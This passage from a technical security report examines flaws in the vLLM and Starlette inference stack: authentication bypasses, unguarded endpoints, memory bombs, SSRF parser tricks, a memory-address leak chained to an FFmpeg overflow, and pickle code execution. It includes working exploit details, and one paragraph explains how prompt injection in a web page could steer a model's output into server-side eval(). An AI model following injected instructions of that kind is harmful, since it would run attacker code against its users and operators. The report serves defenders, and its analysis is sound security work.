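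SecWest criticises the long wait and says that Starlette's developers then released the fix quietly. The changelog for 1.0.1 has one line about the fix, that Starlette now ignores a malformed Host header when it builds `request.url`, with no mention of security. An operator who read only the changelog would have had little reason to upgrade that day. Starlette did publish a security advisory on GitHub, so the complaint is mainly about the lack of a wider warning to the many projects that depend on Starlette.

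Trylesinski objects to parts of X41's conduct. X41's first message set a deadline of about a month and offered a call in two or five days, which Trylesinski considers unreasonable for people who maintain these projects in their spare time. X41 withdrew the deadline after the maintainers complained. Near the end, it suggested publishing the advisory before a patch was available. Trylesinski calls this a horrible practice because attackers would learn about the flaw while users could only wait for a fix. Trylesinski also disliked the branded website and its scanner, but says X41's staff were mostly polite and acted in good faith.

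Trylesinski is probably right that publishing before a patch would have done more harm than good. X41's advisory lists several workarounds, including nginx, but operators would have had to hear about one, understand it and change a running system. Many would not have done so in time, and attackers would have needed only one malformed header. The stronger criticism is that a small patch the developers had already proposed took so long to come out.

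OSTIF, which managed the vLLM audit, defended the maintainer in a notice on 26 May. It pointed out how many projects the fix protected, said the maintainer owed users nothing, and asked readers to donate. OSTIF also wrote that Starlette's severity rating badly understates the danger to the programs built on it, and that it was publishing more details because people were slow to upgrade.

### How the fix spread

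The public CVE record for BadHost appeared on the evening of 26 May, five days after the patch, according to GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database. Red Hat (2026) opened its own bug record about an hour later. GitHub's reviewers approved the advisory for GitHub's main database on 4 June, two weeks after the patch. Automated tools that rely on reviewed entries would not have warned users until then.

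vLLM's advisory followed on 16 June, and NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, received the record on 22 June. An operator who watched only for vLLM's own flaws could therefore have gone almost four weeks after the Starlette release without an alert.

Red Hat sells a packaged version of vLLM called AI Inference Server. The build numbers of its fixed images look like timestamps. If they are, Red Hat built the images for version 3.3 on 25 June, five weeks after Starlette's release, and those for the older version 3.2 on 2 July. The 3.3 images fixed both CVEs, and NVD lists version 3.2 as fixed for the vLLM flaw. Red Hat also had to fix Satellite, a product for managing Linux machines, and an Ansible automation chatbot, because both contain Starlette. GCVE's record, last updated in October, still listed no fixed build for Red Hat's Enterprise Linux AI 3 or OpenShift Lightspeed.

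SUSE and Debian both added the fix to old versions of Starlette. SUSE patched version 0.41.3, and Debian's first fixed package for its bookworm release is `0.26.1-1+deb12u1`. Everything after the hyphen is Debian's own numbering, which a scanner has to read to tell the fixed package from the vulnerable original. Debian did not fix its older bullseye release and classed the flaw there as a minor issue.

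Testing how a server behaves avoids this confusion. The scanner on badhost.org sends a malformed request to a server and examines the response. The scan tests the whole deployment, so a server with an old version of Starlette may pass because nginx rejects the request. That server could become vulnerable later if someone makes it reachable without going through nginx. X41 also published search rules that find risky uses of `request.url` in source code.

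### Three scores for one mistake

Starlette's advisory rates the severity of the flaw at 6.5 (moderate), and X41 rates it at 7 (high). vLLM's developers rated the resulting authentication bypass in vLLM at 9.1 (critical), according to OSV.

Starlette and vLLM both used CVSS 3.1, and they agreed on how easy the attack is. It works over the network, has low complexity, and needs neither an account nor any action by a user. With these ratings, the exploitability part of the score is 3.89 for both. The gap comes entirely from the damage. Starlette's advisory rates the damage to confidentiality and integrity as low, which counts as 0.22 each, and the damage to availability as none. vLLM's rates confidentiality and availability as high, 0.56 each, and integrity as none:

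```
Starlette   6.42 × [1 − 0.78 × 0.78] = 2.51    2.51 + 3.89 = 6.40, rounded up to 6.5
vLLM        6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 0.44] = 5.18    5.18 + 3.89 = 9.07, rounded up to 9.1
```

vLLM's ratings are open to argument too. Someone who gets past the key check can take up the GPUs, which supports the high rating for availability. But they get the same access as an ordinary customer with a key, and that doesn't normally include other people's prompts. The high rating for confidentiality makes most sense if the model itself is private.

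X41 used the newer CVSS 4.0, which rates damage to the flawed component separately from damage to other systems. X41 recorded no damage to Starlette, high damage to confidentiality and integrity in the systems that use it, and that an attack depends on certain conditions in the deployment. The two CVSS versions calculate scores differently, so the half-point difference between 6.5 and 7 means little. SecWest says the discoverers consider the flaw critical, a higher rating than the one in X41's own advisory.

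The argument for scoring Starlette by itself is that the library leaks nothing on its own. Trylesinski argues that the bypass requires an application whose middleware decides access based on the path, code that takes that path from the rebuilt URL, and the absence of a proxy that rejects the header. Starlette's developers control none of these conditions. Many programs that use Starlette never read `request.url` for security, and a critical rating would push their operators to make an emergency upgrade they don't need. vLLM's developers know how their own check works and can score it accurately.

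This works only if someone examines each affected program and publishes a score for it. An audit team did that for vLLM, but a company's internal tool built on FastAPI has no CVE of its own, so Starlette's score may be the only warning its operators get. Many teams deal with moderate flaws last. Programmers also had good reason to trust `request.url.path`, since X41 notes that users would not expect it to differ from the path the client requested. A library that returns a wrong value is partly responsible for what programs do with it.

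The CVSS 3.1 user guide tells analysts to score a library for a reasonable worst-case use and then to calculate a new score for each program that uses it. Using the path to check access is common, and bypassing such a check can expose a whole application, so 6.5 looks too low even for the library alone. The guide also supports vLLM's decision to publish a separate score.

On 2 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added BadHost to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and set a deadline of 16 September for applying the fix. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA also added a flaw in the gateway LiteLLM that day. In an assessment reproduced by GCVE, CISA rates BadHost's technical impact as only partial, but says that attackers can automate the attack and could combine it with a LiteLLM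 flaw, CVE-2026-42271.

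## Which endpoints vLLM's API key does not protect

Since version 0.22.0, a malformed Host header no longer gets a request past vLLM's API key check, but the check covers only some of the server's endpoints. Anyone who can connect to the server can run the model through other endpoints without a key, and can often stop it for everyone else.

### How the check works

An operator turns on the API key check with the `--api-key` option or the `VLLM_API_KEY` environment variable. The client must then send the key as a bearer token, which gives access to anyone who holds it. The middleware in vLLM's source code rejects any other kind of credential in the Authorization header.

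An operator can set several API keys in vLLM but can't give them different rights, so anyone with a key can use every endpoint the keys protect. One of these is `/v1/load_lora_adapter`, which loads a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves. This endpoint is off by default, but if an operator switches it on, any customer with a key can call it unless a proxy or network rule blocks the request.

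The key matters only for paths with a guarded prefix. Chaudary (2026), in *Self-Hosted LLM for Sensitive Data*, quotes the list from version 0.33.0:

```
GUARDED_PREFIX = ("/v1", "/v2", "/inference", "/cohere")
```

The documentation for vLLM 0.17 and 0.20 lists only `/v1` as protected, so anyone could generate text through `/inference/v1/generate` without a key. By vLLM 0.26, the list also included `/v2` and `/inference`, so that endpoint required the key.

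The `/cohere` prefix, for endpoints compatible with the AI company Cohere, came later. In September 2026, vLLM's documentation listed `/cohere/v2/chat/render` as protected but gave only three prefixes, none matching that path. Either the documentation was out of date or the endpoint was unprotected for a while. The October documentation includes `/cohere` as a fourth prefix.

With a check built this way, the API key does not protect a new endpoint outside the guarded prefixes until someone adds a matching prefix to the list.

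### What a stranger can reach

The table is based on the open endpoints in vLLM's current documentation.

| Group | Examples | Switched on by | What a stranger can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | `/invocations`, `/pooling`, `/classify` | On by default | Run the model |
| Control | `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/update_weights` | On by default for models that generate text | Stop the service, cancel requests, possibly change the model |
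| Information | `/version`, `/load`, `/metrics` | On by default | Learn the software version and how busy the server is |
| Tokenizer details | `/tokenizer_info` | `--enable-tokenizer-info-endpoint` | Read the chat template |
| Development | `/collective_rpc`, `/sleep`, `/server_info` | `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1` | Call the engine's internal functions |
| Profiling | `/start_profile`, `/stop_profile` | `--profiler-config` | Start and stop performance recording |
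| Plugins | Any path outside the guarded prefixes | Naming the plugin in `VLLM_PLUGINS` | Whatever the plugin allows |
| gRPC | A separate port | `--grpc-port` | Run the model, pause it or shut it down |

`/invocations`, which runs inference, is the most useful endpoint for someone without a key. It exists for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service, which sends all its inference requests to that path. vLLM identifies the type of each request from its body and calls the same function as the matching `/v1` endpoint.

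The other inference endpoints perform narrower tasks. `/classify` assigns labels to a text, `/pooling` returns numbers that represent it, and `/score` and `/rerank` rate how well texts match. vLLM also offers scoring and reranking at `/v1/score` and `/v1/rerank`, which do require a key.

On 9 November 2026, Chaudary tested the key check from vLLM 0.33.0 with four requests:

```
POST /v1/chat/completions   without key   401 (unauthorized)
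POST /v1/chat/completions   with key      200 (success)
POST /invocations           without key   200 (success)
GET  /metrics               without key   200 (success)
```

The test machine had no GPU, so Chaudary put vLLM's unmodified middleware in front of a small Starlette application whose endpoints returned fixed text. The middleware let the request to `/invocations` through. vLLM's source code, which Chaudary also checked, shows that a full server would then run the model.

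An attacker can use some of the unprotected control endpoints to interrupt the service. `/pause` stops generation until someone calls `/resume`, and the attacker can then call `/pause` again. `/scale_elastic_ep` starts a scaling operation, which can also interrupt the service. `/abort_requests` cancels requests in progress, but it is unclear whether servers started without `--tokens-only` still have the unguarded version. The current documentation lists this endpoint twice, once with no condition and once for servers started with that flag, and recommends a guarded version at `/inference/v1/abort_requests` for other servers.

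`/update_weights` is for reinforcement learning, in which a training program repeatedly sends improved weights to the server that generates the answers it trains on. A stranger who managed to use this endpoint could change the answers every user gets, which is harder to notice than an outage. They would also need a way to supply the new weights, so the risk is probably mainly to servers already set up for such training.

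The documentation for vLLM 0.17 lists three control endpoints that the API key does not protect, and the current documentation lists nine. Some of the additions only report a status, such as whether generation is paused.

Several unprotected endpoints give out information about the server. Load balancers need `/health` to check whether a server is working, and they often have no key. `/version` is more useful to an attacker, who can look up that version's known flaws. `/metrics` gives the model's name, throughput, queue length and KV cache statistics. `/tokenizer_info` can reveal the instructions an operator has written into a chat template.

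**Development mode.** `/collective_rpc` is the most dangerous endpoint in the table. It accepts a remote procedure call (RPC), in which the client sends the name of a function and vLLM runs it in the engine's worker processes. Other development endpoints clear caches, show the server's configuration in detail or put the engine to sleep. vLLM's developers advise never setting `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1` in production. The risk is that someone sets it to investigate a problem and forgets to remove it, or copies a colleague's test configuration that includes it.

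An endpoint plugin is a separate package that adds endpoints to vLLM, and these endpoints can call `collective_rpc`. The API key protects them only if their paths begin with a guarded prefix, so a plugin that uses other paths has to check credentials itself. A plugin can also register a path that vLLM already uses, such as `/v1/chat/completions`, and replace the original function. vLLM does not yet check for such conflicts.

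vLLM loads an endpoint plugin only if the operator names it. A plugin that also changes the engine has a second part, which belongs to a group that vLLM loads by default in every worker process. An operator who installs the package but never switches on its endpoints may therefore still be running the engine part.

**gRPC** is a protocol that programs often use to call each other, and vLLM offers it on a separate port. The API key doesn't apply to this port, which has no authentication or encryption. The port listens on the same network address as the web server, so if the operator has made the web server reachable from outside, only a firewall or similar network rule keeps outsiders off the gRPC port. A proxy that filters web requests doesn't help, because an attacker can connect to the gRPC port directly.

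In version 0.26, the gRPC service could only generate text. By September 2026, it could also pause generation, put the engine to sleep and start weight updates. The October documentation adds a command that shuts down the engine.

### Guessing a key from response times

Until October 2025, vLLM checked API keys with an ordinary string comparison, which took longer the more characters the client had right, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59425* (2025). An attacker could try each possible first character many times, keep the one with the slowest responses, and then do the same for the second.

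This needs far fewer guesses than trying whole keys. Suppose a key has 32 characters and each can take 16 values:

```
whole keys              16^32   = about 3 × 10^38 guesses
one character at a time 16 × 32 = 512 guesses
```

The attacker has to repeat each of the 512 guesses many times, because comparing one more character takes at most a few nanoseconds and network delays vary by much more. The attack would be easier from a machine in the same data centre than from across the internet.

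vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.11.0, and response times no longer show how much of a key is right. Even a partial match between two hashes would tell an attacker nothing, because a key with one wrong character has a completely different hash. The code also goes through all the valid keys even after it has found a match.

OSV's record gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.5, and Red Hat's *CVE-2025-59425* page rates it Important. The Python community's record, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2026* (2026), appeared nine months after the first record. A scanner that used only the Python database could have missed the flaw until then.

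### Documented behaviour or a flaw

vLLM's developers treat the open endpoints as documented behaviour. They list them, warn operators not to rely on `--api-key` alone, and recommend a reverse proxy that forwards only chosen endpoints and does its own authentication. The project's security policy, which rxho/vllm's *Security Policy* reproduces, refers researchers to the same documentation for its security assumptions.

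There is a good case for leaving access control to a proxy, which can give each user separate rights, limit how many requests they send and keep a log. vLLM's key check does none of these. Some of the unprotected endpoints also exist for systems that control access themselves. SageMaker, for example, checks who is calling before it passes a request to `/invocations`.

Reports on huntr, a site where researchers submit flaws in AI software, show what the project treats as a vulnerability. huntr's *vllm-project / vllm* page lists nine reports about the open endpoints or the prefix check, dated between 13 February and 30 March 2026. Five are marked "not applicable", including one on `/collective_rpc` and one on `/update_weights`. The other four, including one on `/invocations`, are marked as duplicates, which is weaker evidence because it means only that someone had reported the same thing earlier.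 However, a February report on `/scale_elastic_ep` was marked "not applicable" and the two later reports on scaling were marked as duplicates, so those two were probably rejected for the same reason.

The same page lists an older report of a denial of service through `/v1/completions` and `/v1/embeddings`, for which a researcher received $750 and a CVE in December 2024. Stopping the server through an endpoint designed to stop it does not count as a vulnerability, although this unintended crash did.

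The main objection is that a flag called `--api-key` leads people to expect more protection than it provides. The help text in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* states that if operators provide a key, the server will require it in the header, and lists no exceptions. An operator who sets a key and sees a test request to `/v1/chat/completions` refused without it could reasonably conclude that every endpoint requires the key.

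Red Hat treated the gap at `/invocations` as a flaw in its AI Inference Server and opened a bug record on 30 June 2025 (*CVE-2025-6920 ai-inference-server*, 2025). Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6920* page lists the flaw as an authentication bypass with a moderate score of 5.3. The timing flaw scored higher, at 7.5, even though calling `/invocations` takes only one request and no statistical analysis. The scores differ only because Red Hat rated the damage to confidentiality as low, while the timing flaw's record rates it as high. A stolen key does give an attacker more access, since it also works on the protected endpoints.

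Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication*, a setup guide for version 3.5, could mislead operators. Its table lists only `/health` and `/ping` as needing no key and omits `/invocations`, so readers can't tell from the table whether that endpoint is open. The guide calls the key basic protection and recommends encryption for production, but encryption doesn't stop a stranger from calling an endpoint that needs no key.

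The advice to use a proxy is sound, but it doesn't justify letting unknown paths through when an operator has set a key. vLLM's developers could instead require the key on every path except a few, such as `/health`. Any new endpoint they forgot to classify would then be locked. Some monitoring tools and training programs would stop working until their operators gave them a key, but those operators would notice the problem quickly, whereas an operator with an open `/invocations` may not notice until a stranger has used it.

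## Flaws in handling images, audio, templates and model output

After the key check, or on an endpoint that has none, vLLM has to process what the client sent. For a text-only model, this takes fairly little code: a JSON parser, a chat template and a tokenizer. A model that accepts pictures, sound and video also needs software to download and decode files. vLLM uses Pillow for images and, by default, OpenCV for video. OpenCV passes most video decoding to FFmpeg, which can read hundreds of formats. The client chooses the format, so a decoder that hardly anyone uses can be as easy to reach as the one for JPEG. Most of these decoders use C for speed, and C code that mishandles a malformed file can overwrite other data in memory.

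Files in some formats are programs. An EPS image is a program written in PostScript, and Pillow calls an interpreter, Ghostscript, to draw it. Corgea, which makes code-scanning tools, lists a vLLM advisory on EPS images that can crash the server or run code on it (CVE-2026-115915). Chat templates are also programs, and vLLM has accepted them from clients.

### Small files that fill the memory

A decompression bomb is a small file that becomes huge when a program decodes it. vLLM refuses audio files larger than 25 MB, but until June 2026 it didn't limit their size after decoding. Opus, an audio format, can store speech at 6 kilobits per second, and at that rate a 25 MB file holds about 8.7 hours. vLLM's decoder turned the whole recording into samples of four bytes each. Opus decoders normally produce 48,000 samples a second, so the total is:

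```
8.7 hours = 31,320 seconds
31,320 × 48,000 × 4 bytes = about 6 billion bytes
```

This roughly matches the 5.7 GB in vLLM's advisory, 232 times the size of the upload. The code collected the samples in small chunks, and joining them created a second full copy. Memory use peaked at about 14.9 GB, or roughly 600 times the size of the upload. Nine such requests at once would exhaust a machine with 128 GB.

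OSV's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) scores the flaw 6.5 and lists 0.23.1rc0 as the first fixed version. That score is for an attacker who has an account or key, but according to vLLM's advisory, an attacker needs neither. The score should be 7.5 on a server without a key.

vLLM now has two limits on decoded audio. A recording can last at most 600 seconds, and its samples can take up at most 256 MiB, or about 268 million bytes. The table shows how they apply to three single-channel files.

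| File | Length according to its header | Decoded size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 10-minute recording | 600 s | 115 million bytes | Accepted |
| The 8.7-hour Opus file | 31,320 s | 6 billion bytes | Over both limits |
| The same number of samples, with a header that claims 4.8 million samples a second | 313 s | 6 billion bytes | Under the time limit, over the size limit |

The last file shows why vLLM needs both. A program can calculate a recording's length by dividing the number of samples by the sample rate, but the attacker writes the sample rate in the header. Inflating that rate makes a long recording look short without reducing the memory its samples take up.

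Images are easier to check, because the header gives the width and height. vLLM multiplies them and rejects any image above about 179 million pixels before allocating memory for it. Pillow uses four bytes per pixel for an ordinary colour image, so the largest permitted one needs about 680 MiB. An attacker gains little by understating the dimensions, because the decoder uses the same numbers to allocate memory.

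Clients can also send embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent text or media. PyTorch can store them in a sparse form, which contains only the non-zero values, their positions and the dimensions of the full table. A sparse table of a million rows and 100,000 columns with one non-zero value fits in a few hundred bytes. Written out in full at two bytes per value, it needs 200 GB. vLLM now calculates the full size from the declared dimensions and refuses anything above 2 GiB before expanding it. (Loading these embeddings through PyTorch has also caused more serious flaws than running out of memory.)

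A limit protects the server only if the server checks it before using much memory or processing time. vLLM already had a 30-second setting for audio clips, but applied it after decoding the whole file. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-55646 Detail*, versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 also read an entire audio upload into memory before checking the 25 MB limit. Even a limit checked early covers only one file, so many simultaneous requests can still exhaust the memory.

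### Fetching media from internal addresses

When a client sends an image URL, vLLM's shared download class, MediaConnector, fetches the file. From version 0.5.0 until 0.11.0, MediaConnector did not restrict which hosts a client could name, according to OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* (2025). That left servers open to server-side request forgery (SSRF) against their internal networks. LMDeploy's image loader had a similar flaw, described in Vulners' *CVE-2026-33626*.

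vLLM expects a picture, so if an internal service returns a page of text, decoding should fail and the attacker normally won't see the page. Error messages and response times can still reveal which addresses have a service running. The request can also do damage by itself. vLLM's advisory gives an example from llm-d, a system that runs vLLM across many machines: a forged request could report a false level of KV cache use and cause llm-d to add or remove servers at the wrong time. The advisory also argues against leaving the problem to llm-d, which can't easily tell a download that vLLM needs from one that an attacker requested.

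In version 0.11.0, vLLM's developers added an optional allowlist of download domains. Without one, vLLM will download from any host. A permitted site can still redirect the download to an internal address, so vLLM has a separate setting to refuse redirects.

The allowlist depends on finding the host name in the address correctly. Python programs can choose from several URL parsers, and they disagree about backslashes. Take this address, in which only the first name is on the allowlist:

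```
https://allowed.example\@internal.example/
```

In a URL, an `@` can separate a user name from the host. If a URL contains `allowed.example\@internal.example`, the library urllib3 ends the host at the backslash and treats the rest as a path, so it reads the host as `allowed.example`. The library yarl treats the backslash as part of the user name, so it reads the host as `internal.example`.

vLLM's original check used Python's built-in parser, `urlparse`, while the download used urllib3. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2020* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit the difference to get past the allowlist. The developers switched the check to urllib3 in version 0.14.1. However, vLLM has two versions of the download function, and the asynchronous one, which lets the server do other work while it waits, uses yarl. The address above passed the new check, and the asynchronous function then connected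 to the internal host. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3411* (2026) lists this flaw as fixed in 0.17.0.

The earlier repair probably caused the later flaw. Like yarl, `urlparse` reads the hostname after the `@`, so the check and the asynchronous download would have used the same hostname until the developers changed the check. OSV lists only versions 0.15.1 and 0.16.0 as affected, which fits this explanation. The mistake is of the same kind as BadHost, where middleware and router used different versions of one path. A more reliable design would parse the address once and pass the result to the download function.

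Some of vLLM's code did not use MediaConnector. The batch runner, which processes a file of requests, had its own download function with no domain check from version 0.16.0 until 0.19.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34753 Detail*. The code for one model, MiMo-V2-Omni, also fetched images and audio directly. OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026) explains that this bypassed both the domain allowlist and the setting that restricts which local files a client can name. A client could therefore make vLLM open any file that its process had permission to read. Operators serving this model were exposed until version 0.26.0, even if they had set up both restrictions correctly.

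### A leaked address and a flaw in a video decoder

CVE-2026-22778 combined two flaws, one in vLLM and one in FFmpeg, and together they allowed remote code execution. The FFmpeg flaw was in its decoder for JPEG 2000, an image format that can also supply the frames of a video. Such a video can store brightness at full resolution and each of its two colour channels at half the width and half the height. A small table in the file states which channel is which. FFmpeg followed this table even when it assigned the brightness data to a block of memory meant for a colour channel. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) works through a frame of 150 by 64 pixels:

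```
brightness data       150 × 64      = 9,600 bytes
space for one colour   75 × 32      = 2,400 bytes
overflow            9,600 − 2,400   = 7,200 bytes
```

The extra 7,200 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of a function the program will call later. If the attacker replaces that address with the address of a function that runs system commands, the server runs the attacker's command.

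To do this, the attacker has to know where the function is in memory. Operating systems load a program's libraries at random addresses each time it starts, a defence called address space layout randomization (ASLR). A wrong guess will usually crash the server, and by the advisory's estimate there were about 4 billion possibilities.

vLLM's own flaw made guessing unnecessary in practice. If a client sent an invalid image, Pillow raised an error and vLLM returned its text:

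```
cannot identify image file <_io.BytesIO object at 0x7a95e299e750>
```

The number at the end is the memory address of the object that held the upload, which Python includes by default when it describes an object. The object was at a fairly predictable distance from the standard C library, so the message reduced the library's possible addresses from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then send the malicious video.

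The flaw affected vLLM from 0.8.3 until 0.14.1, but only on servers with a video model. Setting an API key didn't prevent the attack, because `/invocations` accepted the same video addresses without a key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* page rates the flaw critical, with a score of 9.8, and offers no workaround that meets the company's standards.

The FFmpeg flaw had been public since 9 September 2025, according to OSV's *JLSEC-2026-648* (2026), about four months before vLLM's developers began their fix. OpenCV's bundled copy of FFmpeg still had the flaw.

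### Why the fix missed newer endpoints

On 9 January 2026, vLLM's developers added a function, `sanitize_message`, that removes memory addresses from error messages. They called it in the error-handling code for vLLM's OpenAI-compatible endpoints. Six days later, they merged new Anthropic-compatible endpoints, including `/v1/messages`, which returned error messages without calling the function.

The security researcher Kai Aizen found the gap, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026) reproduces the report. vLLM has a general error handler that removes addresses, but FastAPI calls it only when an endpoint leaves an error unhandled. The Anthropic-style endpoints caught their own errors and built their own replies, so the general handler never ran. In March, the developers added a token-counting endpoint with the same flaw. In May, they reorganised the speech code, and its live transcription service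 also returned raw error messages. This service uses WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open for messages in both directions, and FastAPI's HTTP error handlers don't cover those messages.

As of 26 May, five lines of code could still leak a memory address. This flaw, CVE-2026-54236, affects versions up to 0.23.0. Its score of 5.3 is much lower than 9.8 because a leaked address does little harm by itself. On a server with a repaired FFmpeg, an attacker would need another memory flaw to exploit the leak.

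Aizen suggested cleaning every outgoing error in middleware, so that developers adding endpoints wouldn't have to remember to do it. This is better than correcting the five lines, provided the middleware also handles WebSocket messages. Aizen also recommended a broader search pattern. The existing one matched only lowercase addresses followed by a `>`, so it would miss an object whose description had a slightly different format.

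### Templates and patterns that take too long

From vLLM version 0.5.1 until 0.11.0, a client could include its own chat template in a request. These templates are written in Jinja, which allows nested loops, and four nested loops of 1,000 steps each run the innermost line a trillion times. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026) describes how a malicious template could use up processor time or memory until the server stopped responding.

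Refusing the `chat_template` field would not have been enough. Clients could also send `chat_template_kwargs`, a dictionary of extra settings for the template. In simplified form, vLLM combined the settings like this:

```
options = {"chat_template": server_template}
options.update(chat_template_kwargs)
```

In Python, `update` replaces any existing entry with the same name, so an attacker could replace the server's template by putting a `chat_template` entry in the dictionary.

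The same dictionary caused another flaw, which the developers fixed one release later, in 0.11.1. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026), a client could use the dictionary to turn on an internal option called `tokenize`. vLLM then converted the text to tokens in the API server's event loop, the single thread that switches between all requests, so a long enough text made everyone else wait. Corgea's list includes a newer flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-115918, in which the endpoint `/v1/responses` bypasses the setting that decides whether to trust a client's template. It would be safer to accept only named settings that a template needs.

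Regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, can cause similar delays. A client can send one to request structured output, such as a date. Before the model starts writing, a library converts the expression into a state machine, which tracks what may come next. For some expressions, each extra repetition doubles the number of states, so thirty more multiply it by about a billion. A request of normal length can therefore keep the processor busy for a very long time.

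vLLM offers several libraries for this job. CVE-2026-55574 covers two of them, xgrammar and outlines, which had no time limit on the conversion. A separate flaw, CVE-2026-73556, covers the same omission in lm-format-enforcer, and its advisory calls it a "missed sibling" of the earlier one. A time limit is a sensible fix because it works without anyone having to predict which expressions will be slow, but it has to cover every library. Errors in this part of the server can also do more damage than delays. CVE-2026-105757 describes three places where an error in one client's structured-output request could shut down EngineCore and end the service for everyone.

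### Model output that ran as code

Applications can run functions, such as one that looks up the weather, based on a language model's output. The client describes the available functions, called tools, in its request, and the model outputs the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. Models format these calls in different ways, so vLLM has a separate parser for each format.

In July 2025, vLLM's developers added a parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from Alibaba, to turn text such as `25` or `true` into Python values. According to Miggo, if a value had no recognised type and wasn't valid JSON, the parser passed it to `eval()`, which runs its input as Python code. If the model wrote a command in place of a value such as a city name, the server would run it.

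According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), the operator had to turn on tool calling and choose the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the tool's description had to leave the value's type undefined or unrecognised. An attacker could meet the last condition easily because the attacker writes that description. The attacker also had to get the model to produce the code, but models will often copy text when a user asks them to. The flaw received a score of 8.8. It affected versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1, and the developers released a patch on 20 August 2025, the day they disclosed it, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141* page.

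The programmer may have chosen `eval()` because models sometimes write Python values such as `True` and `None`, which are not valid JSON. Python's `ast.literal_eval` is a safer way to parse these because it accepts plain values but rejects function calls.

The client's text determines much of what the model writes, but a programmer might trust the output more than that text because it appears to come from the server. Other people's text can also influence the output. In an attack called prompt injection, instructions hidden in a web page may change the model's reply when an honest user asks for a summary of the page. Someone with no access to the server could therefore have tried to reach `eval()` through a page that one of its users asked the model to read. Code that handles a model's reply should apply the same checks as code that handles a request.

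vLLM also has an optional demonstration tool that runs model-written Python on purpose. The tool uses a Docker container, which separates the code from the rest of the machine. However, the container has network access by default, so the code may be able to reach internal services and the cloud metadata address. This gives an attacker another route to the addresses that the media allowlist is meant to block.

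### Fixes that cover only one copy

Several of these repairs worked where the developers applied them but left the same fault elsewhere. After fixing the audio bomb in the transcription endpoint, vLLM's developers published another advisory, CVE-2026-57173, for audio in `/v1/chat/completions`. Video has a similar history. One flaw let a client send an unlimited number of frames (CVE-2026-34755). vLLM has a ceiling on the `num_frames` setting, but the code for Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL used another setting, `max_frames`, which the client could control and the ceiling didn't cover (CVE-2026-105758).

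Some of this duplication is justified. Each model expects the image size or selection of frames it was trained on, and models differ in how much memory they need for the same file. Corgea lists a flaw in the code for Phi-4's audio encoder, which stored a table comparing every part of a recording with every other part (CVE-2026-115913). Doubling the length of the recording quadruples the table's size, and one recording of the maximum permitted length could crash the engine. A general limit on duration has to suit many models, so it can be too high for a model like Phi-4.

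Downloading a file is different because no model needs its own way to do it. The developers could add an automated test that rejects new model code that calls a download function directly instead of using MediaConnector. Such a test would probably have caught the MiMo-V2-Omni flaw before release. It would not have caught the backslash flaw, which was in MediaConnector itself, but a single repair to MediaConnector protects every model that uses it.

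## Messages and model files that can run code

The Qwen3-Coder parser ran text as code because of a programming mistake. Loading a pickle can run code even when the loader works as intended, because the format lets whoever made the data choose a function for the loader to call. Inference servers have used pickle for messages between their own processes and for model files.

### How loading a pickle runs code

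A JSON file can contain only numbers, text, lists and similar plain data, and the program that reads it decides what to do with them. Pickle has to save almost any Python object, including objects that a program can rebuild only by calling a function. A pickle is therefore a short list of instructions, and one of the possible instructions is to call a named function with given values. A class can choose that function through a special method called `__reduce__`:

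```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("Hello from the pickle",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting())    # save the object
pickle.loads(data)                 # load it: prints the greeting
```

The saved data contains the name `print`, the text and an instruction to call `print` with that text. It does not include the `Greeting` class, so the last line would print the greeting even in a program without that class. An attacker would replace `print` with a function that runs system commands.

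Checking an object after unpickling it doesn't help, because any function called by the pickled data has already run. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes how LMDeploy unpickled a message from another machine and then tested whether the result was of the expected type. LMDeploy's developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-76850, in version 0.16.0.

### Why serving systems send Python objects

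When a model is too large for one GPU, operators split it across several. At every step, the worker processes need a list of the requests to run, the tokens to process and the locations of the KV cache blocks. In Python, this information is usually a nested object. Pickle turns it into bytes with one function call and back into an object with another. Developers can also use JSON or MessagePack, a compact binary format that normally holds only plain data, but they must then define the fields of each message and write code to rebuild the objects.

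Workers on the same machine can read the bytes from shared memory, a region that several processes have access to. Workers on other machines receive them through a network socket, often a ZeroMQ one. The Python package for ZeroMQ has a convenient method for this, `recv_pyobj()`, which does roughly the following:

```python
message = socket.recv()
return pickle.loads(message)
```

ZeroMQ accepts connections from anyone unless a developer turns on its authentication. If a server calls `recv_pyobj()` on an unauthenticated socket, anyone who can get a message to that socket can run code on the server.

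vLLM's API server now normally sends MessagePack to the engine, and operators have to switch on a setting to allow pickle there. That setting did not cover every route. Corgea lists CVE-2026-115912, in which a client could forge a handle, or reference, to the shared memory that vLLM uses for media. A worker would then call `pickle.loads()` even though the operator had left insecure serialization off. Corgea has two records of the flaw, with scores of 7.5 and 8.8. An operator who had checked the setting would have had good reason to think that clients could not reach pickle.

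### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models, called `recv_pyobj()` on an unauthenticated socket. They then found nearly the same code repeatedly in other inference software. They published the results in November 2025 and called the pattern ShadowMQ.

| Project | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
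| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unrepaired; the newer default engine does not have the flaw |
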